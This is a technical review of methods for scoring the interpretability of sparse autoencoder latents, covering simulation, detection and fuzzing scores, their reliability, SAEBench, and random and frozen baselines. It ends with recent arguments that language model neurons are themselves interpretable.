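| Coverage of concepts by frequency | Claude 3 Sonnet | No |
| Scaling laws for the loss | Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 family, GPT-2 small | Only on GPT-2 small |
| Cost of the reconstruction in pretraining compute | GPT-4 | No |
| Linear and nonlinear error | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Yes |
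| Explained variance with and without the dominant direction | Open models from 70 million to 70 billion parameters | Yes |
| Dictionaries at every layer | Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, up to 35 billion parameters | Yes, though the training data is mostly private |

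## How is the interpretability of a latent judged?

People can't read examples for millions of latents, so language models now write most labels. One model reads passages on which a latent fires and writes a short description. A second model, the judge, gets only the description and predicts where the latent fires in other passages. The accuracy of these predictions is the latent's automated interpretability score. Researchers have developed several such scores, and what each measures depends on which passages the judge sees.

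### Reading the strongest examples

In the simplest method, a person labels a latent from the examples that activate it most strongly. Templeton and colleagues introduced their latents this way, showing examples from the top 20 passages for each one, with shading to mark its activation on every token. This gives a label and an impression of how well it fits, but no score from a judge. The reader doesn't see passages that activate the latent more weakly, or passages that match the label but don't activate it.

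Randomly chosen activations are a harder test. Gao and colleagues found quickly recognisable patterns in the random activations of many latents, but warned that such patterns can create an illusion of interpretability because the explanations they suggest are often too broad. They also acknowledged that a large fraction of the random activations, especially in GPT-4, were "not yet adequately monosemantic", meaning that they did not fit a single concept well enough. They thought that better techniques and larger dictionaries might solve the problem. Although they gave no figure, their observation is about ordinary activations in a production model, unlike the well-known examples from Claude 3 Sonnet.

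### Rating activations from 0 to 3

Templeton and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus for their specificity ratings of the Golden Gate Bridge latent and three others. For each of about 1,000 activations per latent, Opus saw the description and a passage with the activating text highlighted, and chose a rating:

- 3 if the description cleanly identifies the activating text
- 2 if it is only loosely related to that text, or is related to the context nearby
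- 1 if the connection is vague, or is to a part of the passage away from that text
- 0 if it is irrelevant throughout

The team then plotted how often each rating occurred at each activation strength. The strongest activations all fitted their descriptions well, and weaker ones fitted less well. A latent for transport infrastructure, for example, fired weakly on instructions about which holes to use when assembling mechanical parts.

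There are several possible reasons. A latent's activation strength might represent the model's confidence that the concept is present, or how typical the example is, and in either case the label could still be right. Or the autoencoder may have separated concepts imperfectly, or the label may be slightly wrong in a way that is visible only in weak activations. Templeton and colleagues were not very concerned, because the largest activations have the most influence on the model's behaviour.

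This test uses only passages on which the latent fired, so the ratings measure specificity and cannot show whether a description is too broad. If the label had been "famous bridges", Opus would presumably have rated the Golden Gate Bridge latent's strongest activations highly, even though almost all of them are about one bridge.

### Simulating every token

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced simulation scoring, originally for neurons. GPT-4 described each neuron and then, with only the description to go on, predicted its value on every token of some test passages. The score is the correlation between the true values a and the predicted values p, over all the tokens:

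r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²]

Here ā and p̄ are averages. A perfect prediction scores 1 and an unrelated one scores about 0. Multiplying all the predictions by a positive constant does not change r, so the judge only has to get the relative sizes right.

OpenAI applied the method to all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. More than 1,000 had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. The high scores were also unreliable. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether these neurons fire on all the text that fits their description and on no other text. It found high error rates even for the descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident.

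Descriptions that are too broad can score well partly because of how test passages are chosen. Simulation takes a lot of computation, so researchers usually test only a few passages that activate the unit strongly and a few random ones. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad for this unit but still scores highly.

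For example, suppose a test of 1,000 tokens contains twelve uses of "stop", and the unit fires equally strongly on ten of them and not at all on the other two. A judge given the broad description predicts that it fires on all twelve, and the correlation between predicted and actual activations is 0.91. In a million tokens of ordinary text containing 100 uses of the word, ten of which activate the unit, the same description would score only 0.32. Strongly activating passages contain few of the uses that would show the description is too broad, and random passages rarely contain the word at all.

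### Four cheaper scores

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, treat a description of a latent as a classifier that should separate passages that activate the latent from passages that don't. They introduced four scores that measure how well a description does this. They recorded the latents' activation values on 10 million tokens of web text. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote a description of each latent from 40 activating passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their values listed. In their main comparisons, each test used 100 activating passages and 100 others. The activating passages included ten from each tenth of the latent's range of activation values.

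| Score | What the judge gets | What the researchers compute | What the score misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The description and whole passages, with nothing marked | How accurately it says which passages activate the latent | Which token activates the latent |
| Fuzzing | The description and passages with some tokens marked, rightly or wrongly | How accurately it says which marks are right | Whether the latent also depends on context |
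| Surprisal | Each passage twice, once after the description and once after the phrase "Various unrelated sentences" | How well the improvement in predicting the passage separates activating passages from others | Patterns that the description does not help a model to predict |
| Embedding | The description and the passages, which a small model turns into vectors | How well the similarity of the vectors separates activating passages from others | Patterns of grammar or wording that barely affect the subject of a passage |

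Surprisal scoring ranks each passage x by log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀), where z is the description, z₀ is the neutral phrase and p is the probability a language model assigns the passage. The surprisal and embedding scores are each the chance that a random activating passage ranks above a random non-activating one. Random guessing would score about 0.5 on any of the four scores.

Scores for the same latent can differ sharply. The description of one latent in Gemma 2 9B began "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". It scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The judge could recognise the right kind of verb when it was marked, but such verbs are so common that the description was little help in finding the passages that activate the latent. Another latent, which fired on words such as "plus", scored 0.73 on simulation but 0.43 on embedding, because passages that contain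 "plus" can be about anything.

Paulo and colleagues report these median scores:

| What they scored | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 latents | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 latents | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 latents | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Randomly initialised autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Descriptions assigned at random | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The trained latents score clearly higher than those of the random autoencoder, though there are stricter baselines. But in the larger Gemma dictionary, a quarter of latents scored 0.63 or less on detection, which is not much better than guessing.

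A weak describer is probably not the main reason. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's descriptions of the Gemma latents scored 0.75 on both tests, and a person's descriptions of 100 latents scored 0.75 and 0.74, almost the same as Llama's. So either many latents have no fitting short description, or the method obscures the pattern. For example, the passages are only 32 tokens long, so the descriptions probably miss latents that depend on longer context. About 15 percent of the latents in the larger Gemma dictionary never fired in the sample, so the method cannot describe them.

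The method's main advantage is its low cost. Describing a million latents costs about $200. Scoring the descriptions costs more. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and 100 passages per latent, detection costs about $5,900 per million latents, fuzzing about $6,800, and simulation at least $36,000. Embedding scores cost only about $500.

### How the examples shape the description

A description also depends on which activations the describer is shown. One Gemma latent fires most strongly on the word "buffer". When shown the latent's strongest examples, the describer labelled it "the concept of a buffer", something that separates or protects. That description scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. When shown examples across the whole range of strengths, the describer added "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television character, and the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.93. The string of letters "buff"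 explains the latent much better than the abstract concept does.

Using the whole range can also produce a worse description. Another latent's strongest examples were about food, and the description based on them scored 0.89 on both tests. When the describer was given examples of all strengths, it wrote a vague description about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 and 0.54. On average, though, sampling the whole range was slightly better, with a median fuzzing score of 0.77, compared with 0.73 for descriptions based on the strongest examples. Paulo and colleagues also found that all their descriptions became less accurate for weaker activations, and that those based on the strongest examples declined fastest, which testing only on strong activations would not have shown.

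### High scores for rare latents

Unlike the 0-to-3 ratings, detection and fuzzing also test a description on passages where the latent does not fire. But half of the test passages activate the latent, while very few passages in ordinary text do. Paulo and colleagues note that most latents are active in less than 0.1 percent of their data.

Suppose a description matches 90 percent of the passages that activate a latent and wrongly matches 10 percent of the others. On a balanced test it is right 90 percent of the time and scores 0.90. Now suppose that the latent fires in one passage in 1,000. In a million passages:

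- The latent fires in 1,000, and the description matches 900 of them.
- It does not fire in 999,000, and the description matches 99,900 of them.
- The description matches 100,800 passages in all, so only 900 / 100,800, or 0.9 percent, of its matches are real firings.

This last figure is the description's precision. Its recall, the share of real firings that it matches, is 90 percent. If the description names a concept, the description's recall is the latent's specificity for that concept, and its precision is the latent's sensitivity to it. So a latent can score 0.90 even if it fails to fire 99 percent of the time when its supposed concept is present.

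For half of the matches to be real, the description must wrongly match no more than about 0.09 percent of other passages. A test with 100 such passages is too small to establish this. A description that wrongly matches 0.5 percent of such passages would produce no false matches in the test about 60 percent of the time, but only 15 percent of its matches in ordinary text would be real.

Random passages also make the test too easy. They seldom contain the word that activates the latent, so they can't show whether the word activates it in any context or only in particular ones. EleutherAI, the research group that developed detection and fuzzing, suggested in 2024 testing descriptions on passages that activate similar latents instead. It also tried the reverse test, in which a model writes ten passages from a description and the researchers count how many activate the latent. For a significant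 fraction of descriptions, the passages did not activate the latent.

Gao and colleagues measured precision and recall directly, but to limit computation they had to describe each latent with a set of token patterns instead of in English. They used an improved version of Neuron-to-Graph, which starts with up to 16 passages that activate the latent and cuts each down to the shortest ending that still produces at least half the original activation. It then replaces tokens one at a time with a filler token. If the latent still activates, that position becomes a wildcard. Matching the patterns against new text doesn't require a language model, so the researchers could count both false matches and missed activations.

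The results varied widely between latents. The patterns for one had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while those for another scored 0.06 and 0.05. A latent with a clear meaning can still score low, because the patterns cannot express anything as abstract as sarcasm. The method is more useful for comparing autoencoders. In GPT-2 small, patterns for TopK latents had more than 1.5 times the recall of patterns for ReLU latents and only slightly lower precision. Gao and colleagues took this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious activations, because TopK in effect sets weak activations to zero.

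### Do the judges agree with people?

Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions fitted about 700 passages, on a four-point scale. Fuzzing scores agreed best with these ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. Surprisal and embedding scores correlated at only 0.34 and 0.32, so they suit rough sorting at most.

Checks from 2026 on newer judges are more encouraging, though small. For *C²R* (2026), which proposes a new way to train autoencoders, three people repeated the describer's and judge's work on 30 latents from Gemma 2 2B. GPT-5-mini's predictions matched theirs 97.3 percent of the time, and the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.74. *From Input to Output* (2026) introduces an agent that describes both what activates a latent and what the latent does to the model's output. On 40 latents, the agent's scores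 had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with those of two human annotators. *RouterInterp* (2026) studies token routing in mixture-of-experts models, not autoencoders, but its judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other.

These studies show that a language model can apply a description roughly as a person would, but not that the description is right or that the test is hard enough. For example, a person given only the broad description of the "don't stop" unit would also mark every "stop".

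### Repeating the measurement

A useful score should also stay about the same when someone else measures it. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored latents from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The study varied the text corpus, the random choice of passages, the describer and the wording of the description, and together these choices affected the scores more than the design of the autoencoder did.

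The team measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents:

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within a latent)

ICC values below 0.5 conventionally count as poor. Detection's ICC was 0.75 on Pythia and 0.85 on Apertus when only the describer changed, but 0.18 and 0.07 when only the random choice of passages changed. Fuzzing, the score that agreed best with people in Paulo and colleagues' study, was the least reliable here. Its ICC stayed below 0.3 even when the description was only paraphrased. A low ICC can partly reflect latents that are about equally interpretable, but the scores still cannot rank them. For simulation and detection, the ten best latents from one random draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as often as expected by chance.

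Average scores varied less than the scores of individual latents. On Pythia, mean detection scores for the four corpora were all between 0.66 and 0.69. Scores from one run can therefore help evaluate a dictionary when averaged over a few hundred latents, but they are weak evidence about any single latent.

Even average scores can be misleading if the test has a flaw. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing tests of GPT-2 small latents on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring latents. The software placed an average of 3.6 marks in the wrongly marked passages and 1.9 in the correctly marked ones. A rule that only counts marks, and is given the number in the wrong passages, scored 0.969, while the language model judges, which read the descriptions, scored 0.838. A rule without that extra information still beat the judges on 500 new latents, 0.902 to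 0.844, though a comparison on Gemma was inconclusive. The current version of Paulo and colleagues' software contains a similar clue to which passages are wrongly marked.

When Chen removed the clue, the score of the one judge tested this way hardly changed, which suggests that this judge was not counting marks. The descriptions also contain some information about the latents. In a simulation test on ordinary passages, another judge's predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the true values when it used the right descriptions and 0.01 when the descriptions were shuffled. Chen concludes that the level of a score is weak evidence about a description unless it beats the best rule that ignores the description, but does not find that published rankings are wrong.

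### SAEBench

All these scores evaluate descriptions of latents. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines one of them with seven other measures to test how well autoencoders do what researchers want.

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text when it runs on the reconstruction |
| Automated interpretability | How well a judge can tell from a description which passages activate a latent |
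| Sparse probing | How accurately one latent, or a few, can detect a concept chosen in advance, such as sentiment |
| Absorption | How often a latent for words with a certain first letter misses some because other latents have taken them over |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing another, such as its language |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of a subject without harming other knowledge |
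| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting a few latents stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as gender when it should detect profession |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting the latents for one category makes only that category harder to detect |

The team trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs, with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. Better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably predict better results on the other measures. On Gemma, Matryoshka autoencoders reconstructed activations slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK ones, but with 40 to 200 active latents per token they did best on five of the eight measures (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP). ReLU autoencoders reconstructed activations worst, but those with more than 200 active latents were best at detecting a concept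 with a single latent.

Interpretability scores were also an unreliable guide. As dictionaries grew, reconstruction and automated interpretability generally improved, but for most designs absorption and SCR got worse. Concepts became harder to isolate, perhaps because larger dictionaries split a concept over more latents. This matters for the production models, whose dictionaries were hundreds of times larger. But the pattern may depend on the model, since Matryoshka's advantage on SCR disappeared on the much smaller Pythia, possibly because Pythia represents the test concepts less well.

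Some of the measures have since performed poorly when tested. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 autoencoders on artificial activations made from known features and compared them with a perfect autoencoder built from those features. Eleven of the 35 scored higher than the perfect one on SCR, and TPP scores at the usual setting had almost no correlation with how well an autoencoder had recovered the features. On Gemma 2 2B, when the test deleted 500 latents, both scores fell during training, so autoencoders scored higher when they had been trained less. Chanin recommends against using either measure.

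SCR and TPP are two of the five measures on which Matryoshka autoencoders did best. The evidence that reconstruction poorly predicts usefulness now comes mainly from absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing. Sparse probing performed reasonably well in the artificial tests, and a version using 113 datasets instead of five was the most reliable measure in the audit.

The automated interpretability score, averaged over a sample of latents, was fairly repeatable. Five runs on one Gemma Scope dictionary gave a mean of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, so a difference of more than about 0.016 between two single runs is unlikely to be due to chance. But the scores of four variants of the Matryoshka design varied more with the random seed used in training than with the variant, so they could not be used to tell the variants apart.

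## Do trained latents beat random directions and ordinary neurons?

An interpretability score depends on the language model, the autoencoder, the text and the judge. To find out how much of the score comes from what the model learned, researchers replace part of the setup with random numbers, or use ordinary neurons instead of latents, and recompute the score. Trained latents usually beat the random substitutes, but the margin is small on several standard measures. Their advantage over neurons has been disputed since late 2026, when Goodfire, an AI start-up, published evidence that neurons in large models are easier to describe than most researchers had believed.

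Such comparisons were already needed for vision models. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a 2013 study in which Szegedy and colleagues found that single neurons in these models seemed no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons. Someone who had looked only at single neurons could have concluded that they were especially interpretable.

A latent will look less noisy than a neuron or random direction without a bias and ReLU, just because the latent's own bias and ReLU remove its weak activations. One early comparison, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, therefore included latents with the bias removed, and these still seemed significantly better than neurons or random directions.

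Paulo and colleagues scored a randomly initialised autoencoder at about 0.55, but this baseline is easy to beat because it was untrained. Two later studies trained their baselines and randomised something else.

### Transformers that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained the autoencoders normally and randomised the language model. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained TopK autoencoders with 32 active latents on the residual stream of five versions of each:

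- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training began
- a model whose weights are all random, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights
- the same, but with the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output, left in place
- a control, in which the trained model receives a new random vector for every token, so that the same word never looks the same twice

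For each autoencoder, 100 latents were scored by fuzzing. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The randomised versions scored lower in the smallest models, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. On measures of reconstruction, too, the randomised models were generally closer to the trained one than to the control.

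A transformer with random weights still receives real text, and each token has its own embedding, which the residual stream carries forward. A latent in a late layer can therefore detect the word "stop" even in an untrained model, and a judge given the description "the word 'stop'" will correctly predict when the latent activates. Multiplying by random weights also preserves sparse structure. If an activation is a sparse sum x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z holds their strengths, then Wx = (WD)z has the same sparse strengths with new directions. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random nonlinear layers make their inputs sparser. They left open which effect matters more in transformers.

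The latents from randomised models do differ from trained ones, but in a way that the score misses. For each latent, the team computed the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t in its strongest examples. A latent that fires only on "stop" has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation evenly between eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later latents respond to more abstract things. In randomised models it tended to be lower, and the latents did not become more complex with depth. High entropy is not a sign of abstraction by itself, since the control, whose latents were close to impossible to describe, had high entropy throughout. Only the trained models had later latents that fired on varied tokens and were still easy to describe.

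Other researchers had found larger differences. Bricken and colleagues reported that automated scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, which fits the wider gap that Heap and colleagues saw in small models. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that chess is unlike language, in which a concept such as "serendipitous" is both rare and tied to a particular word. No single token in the record of a chess game contains the position on the board, so the model has to compute it, which random weights cannot do.

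The result therefore weakens average scores as evidence much more than it weakens the closest tests on Claude 3 Sonnet, because a detector for single tokens would have failed the tests that the code-error and addition latents passed. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score does not show that autoencoders learn anything extra from trained models. Their evidence comes from one family of models and mostly from fuzzing, whose scores for individual latents are unreliable, although detection gave similar curves.

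### Recovering features that researchers planted

In a real model nobody knows the true features, so researchers also test autoencoders on artificial activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation as

x = Σᵢ bᵢ cᵢ fᵢ

where fᵢ is a feature's direction, cᵢ is its strength and bᵢ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. On average 20 features were present at once. The autoencoders had exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so their settings matched the data. For each feature, the team then found the latent whose direction had the highest cosine similarity to it. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

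When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK explained about 67 percent of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a similarity above 0.8. JumpReLU and Matryoshka did about as badly. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, each of the four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features while the others recovered 7 to 9 percent.

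The team ran the same designs on SynthSAEBench, an artificial test by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso in which features are correlated. The table's last column gives the average similarity between each feature and its best-matching latent.

| Design | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, unequal frequencies | SynthSAEBench: explained variance | SynthSAEBench: average best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
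| TopK | 99.9% | 43% | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% | 0.77 | 0.31 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good reconstruction does not guarantee recovery, and on the level of the figures they are right. An explained variance of 0.77 would usually pass as respectable, yet the best matches behind it averaged only 0.31. But on SynthSAEBench the designs that reconstruct better also recover more, so explained variance was still useful for ranking them. (These figures are for 20 active latents. With 100, the order is nearly the same.)

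The features' frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to about 6 in 100, evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, so the most common 43 percent account for about 99 percent of all feature occurrences. The autoencoders recovered the common features almost exclusively, so TopK mostly missed features that rarely occur, much as Anthropic's dictionaries lacked latents for the rarer London boroughs. The other designs also missed more common features. The most common 8 percent of features account for only about 55 percent of occurrences, so an explained variance of 71 percent suggests that part of the reconstruction came from latents that match no feature.

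Korznikov and colleagues argue that real activations would be harder still, because real features are correlated. But their test may be harder than reality in another way, because its features are more crowded. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so 19 other features of similar strength produce interference about √19 × 0.1 = 0.44 times as strong as the feature being read. With 160 features active in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the same calculation gives 0.26. TopK still succeeded when features were equally frequent, so the problem was solvable, and crowding alone does not explain the other three designs' poor results.

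### Freezing half of the autoencoder

For real activations, the same team built baselines by setting part of an autoencoder to random values and training the rest:

- **Frozen decoder.** The directions that latents write to are random and never change.
- **Frozen encoder.** The vectors that determine when latents fire are random and never change, though the thresholds and the decoder can still learn.
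- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction starts at random and can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

They trained these baselines and ordinary autoencoders on 500 million tokens, with 73,728 latents for each of two layers of Gemma 2 2B and 131,072 for one layer of Llama 3 8B. On the middle layer of Gemma, the baselines scored about as well as the ordinary autoencoders: 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for finding a chosen concept with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing one fact about a subject without disturbing others. If these usual measures detect whether an autoencoder has learned the model's features, the ordinary autoencoders should have scored much higher.

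These scores come from more than one baseline. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing and 0.66 on probing. Picking the best baseline for each measure is a reasonable way to find out what each measure can detect, but it makes the baselines look stronger as a group than any one of them is.

A larger problem is that the soft-frozen decoder is not very random. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees, and in a space with thousands of dimensions a vector can do a lot within 37 degrees. Suppose a latent's starting direction has similarity m to some feature. If training can turn the direction until its similarity to the starting point falls to τ, the best similarity to the feature it can reach is

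τm + √(1 − τ²) √(1 − m²)

In 2,304 dimensions, m is typically about 1/√2304, or 0.02. With τ = 0.8, the formula gives 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 1.00, or about 0.62. That is about thirty times the overlap the latent would have with an unrelated feature, so the latent can write mostly to its target and only weakly to everything else.

Korznikov and colleagues calculated that the chance of any starting direction having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, and inferred that this baseline cannot align with meaningful features. However, the calculation does not rule out weaker alignment, such as a cosine similarity of 0.6.

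The team also tried stricter limits. The table sets their results for BatchTopK beside the best match that the formula allows:

| Minimum cosine with starting direction | Best match with a given feature | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (fully frozen) | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
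| 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Explained variance and editing both improve a great deal when the directions can move even the 18 degrees that a cosine limit of 0.95 allows. Most of the score on these two measures therefore depends on learned directions, but roughly learned ones are enough. Probing results barely change until the limit is removed. One likely reason is that probing depends on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, and the encoder was free to learn in every row of this table.

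The fully frozen versions are the better test of randomness, and they do worse. The best frozen decoder explained 58 percent of the variance, compared with 85 percent for the trained autoencoder. Even that decoder had an advantage, because the team drew its directions from a distribution fitted to real activations. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, while trained latents averaged 0.90.

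Ordinary training may itself leave many decoder directions close to where they started. In one JumpReLU run, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5 percent of training and ended at about 0.86, yet most decoder directions had hardly turned by the 5 percent mark. The team took this as evidence that autoencoders succeed by slightly adjusting random directions. But by the arithmetic above, a slight adjustment to a random direction can greatly improve its alignment with a feature.

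### What the frozen baselines reveal about the measures

Part of the criticism still holds, because a good probing score is weak evidence that a dictionary has a latent dedicated to the concept. Sparse probing uses labelled examples to pick the best latent for each concept from more than 70,000 candidates, and with that many, some will correlate with the concept by luck. On Gemma's middle layer, the trained autoencoder scored 0.72 and a frozen encoder scored 0.64. Guessing would score 0.50, so random firing patterns achieved about 60 percent of the trained autoencoder's improvement over guessing. With five latents at a time, the trained autoencoder is separated a little better from the baselines, scoring 0.85 against at most 0.80 for any of them.

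The editing score has a different weakness. It averages whether the targeted fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. On Gemma's later layer and on Llama, the fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53. One broken baseline on Llama, which explained none of the variance and performed exactly at chance on probing, still scored 0.485. Trained and frozen autoencoders scored nearly the same in those two settings, but neither could edit much, so the comparison is little evidence about either.

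Korznikov and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with three random seeds. The trained autoencoder was significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of probing and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing. A test with three seeds on each side has little power, so the other comparisons do not show that the baselines are equally good.

The interpretability result is probably the most important one for anyone reading labels. Even when directions could match a typical feature no better than about 0.6, descriptions of the resulting latents predicted their firing almost as well as descriptions of trained latents did. One of the labels was "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". So a label that predicts when a latent fires does not show that the model uses the latent's direction.

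The paper presents its findings as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". It suggests that the baselines succeed because the encoder learns to select useful combinations from a large random dictionary, but does not claim to have confirmed this. It proposes that anyone introducing a new autoencoder should also train the three baselines and report the gap on each measure. The paper is less careful when it infers that TopK's success on artificial data does not carry over to real activations. It bases this on frozen versions of TopK, which also scored close to the trained version on Gemma. If these measures cannot detect recovery, however, similar scores cannot show that recovery failed.

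Nobody has published frozen baselines for Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4. The dictionaries trained on those models were more than a hundred times larger than those in this study, so probing has more latents that could match a concept by chance.

### Latents against neurons

Latents should at least beat random directions. Neurons are a more practical baseline because they are already part of the model, so they require no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found that latents scored higher for interpretability than neurons did. They also checked whether latents simply duplicated neurons. For 82 percent of latents, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent.

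A correlation of 0.3 is about what you would get between a latent that fires on one concept and a neuron that fires on that concept and nine unrelated ones, if all ten are equally rare and equally strong (1/√10 ≈ 0.32). So for most latents, even the best-matching neuron was either at least that mixed or often inactive when the latent fired. The dictionary therefore contains patterns that no single neuron matches. This doesn't show that latents are the better unit for explaining the model, since it might compute the same patterns with several neurons that each have an understandable function.

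In 2023, Bricken and colleagues scored units in their one-layer model for interpretability on a scale of 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. Neurons began to look more promising with work on circuits, the sets of components that together produce a particular output. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder latents, and they built a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons.

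### Goodfire's case for neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that the field had turned to autoencoders because of a misreading. He had helped produce the original evidence for superposition in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, where a well-known neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now blames the model's messy late layers on its architecture and on weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, he finds 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

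His preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B treats each neuron's positive and negative values as two separate poles. He estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main function, about 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He attributes much of what looked like a mixture of functions to growth during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy", so someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic.

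Cammarata calls the essay an informal working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single thing. The second choice matters most to the argument, because a patient researcher can find a common theme in almost any collection of examples, and more neurons pass under a looser definition of "one job". The theme needs to predict something new, and to do so better than a theme found in the same way for a random direction.

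The technical paper that followed in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), addresses the first requirement. It reports three measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts.

In a test of whether neurons are sparse, keeping only the strongest 7.8 percent of the expert neurons' activations on each token and setting the rest to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9 percent. The weak activations, which are the hardest to explain, therefore contribute little.

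To find out what a neuron does, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. They then grouped its firings by these connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others to the model's output. Grouping by function can unite inputs that look unrelated. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". An existing automated description, based on what activates the neuron, did not mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same moment about 1 percent of the time or less.

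Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions based on the results. A judge using these descriptions could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, when the alternatives were random text. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. In another test, the team switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description, which undid 73 percent of the repairable damage. This test is stronger than an ordinary interpretability score because it weights each wrong prediction by how much it harms the model.

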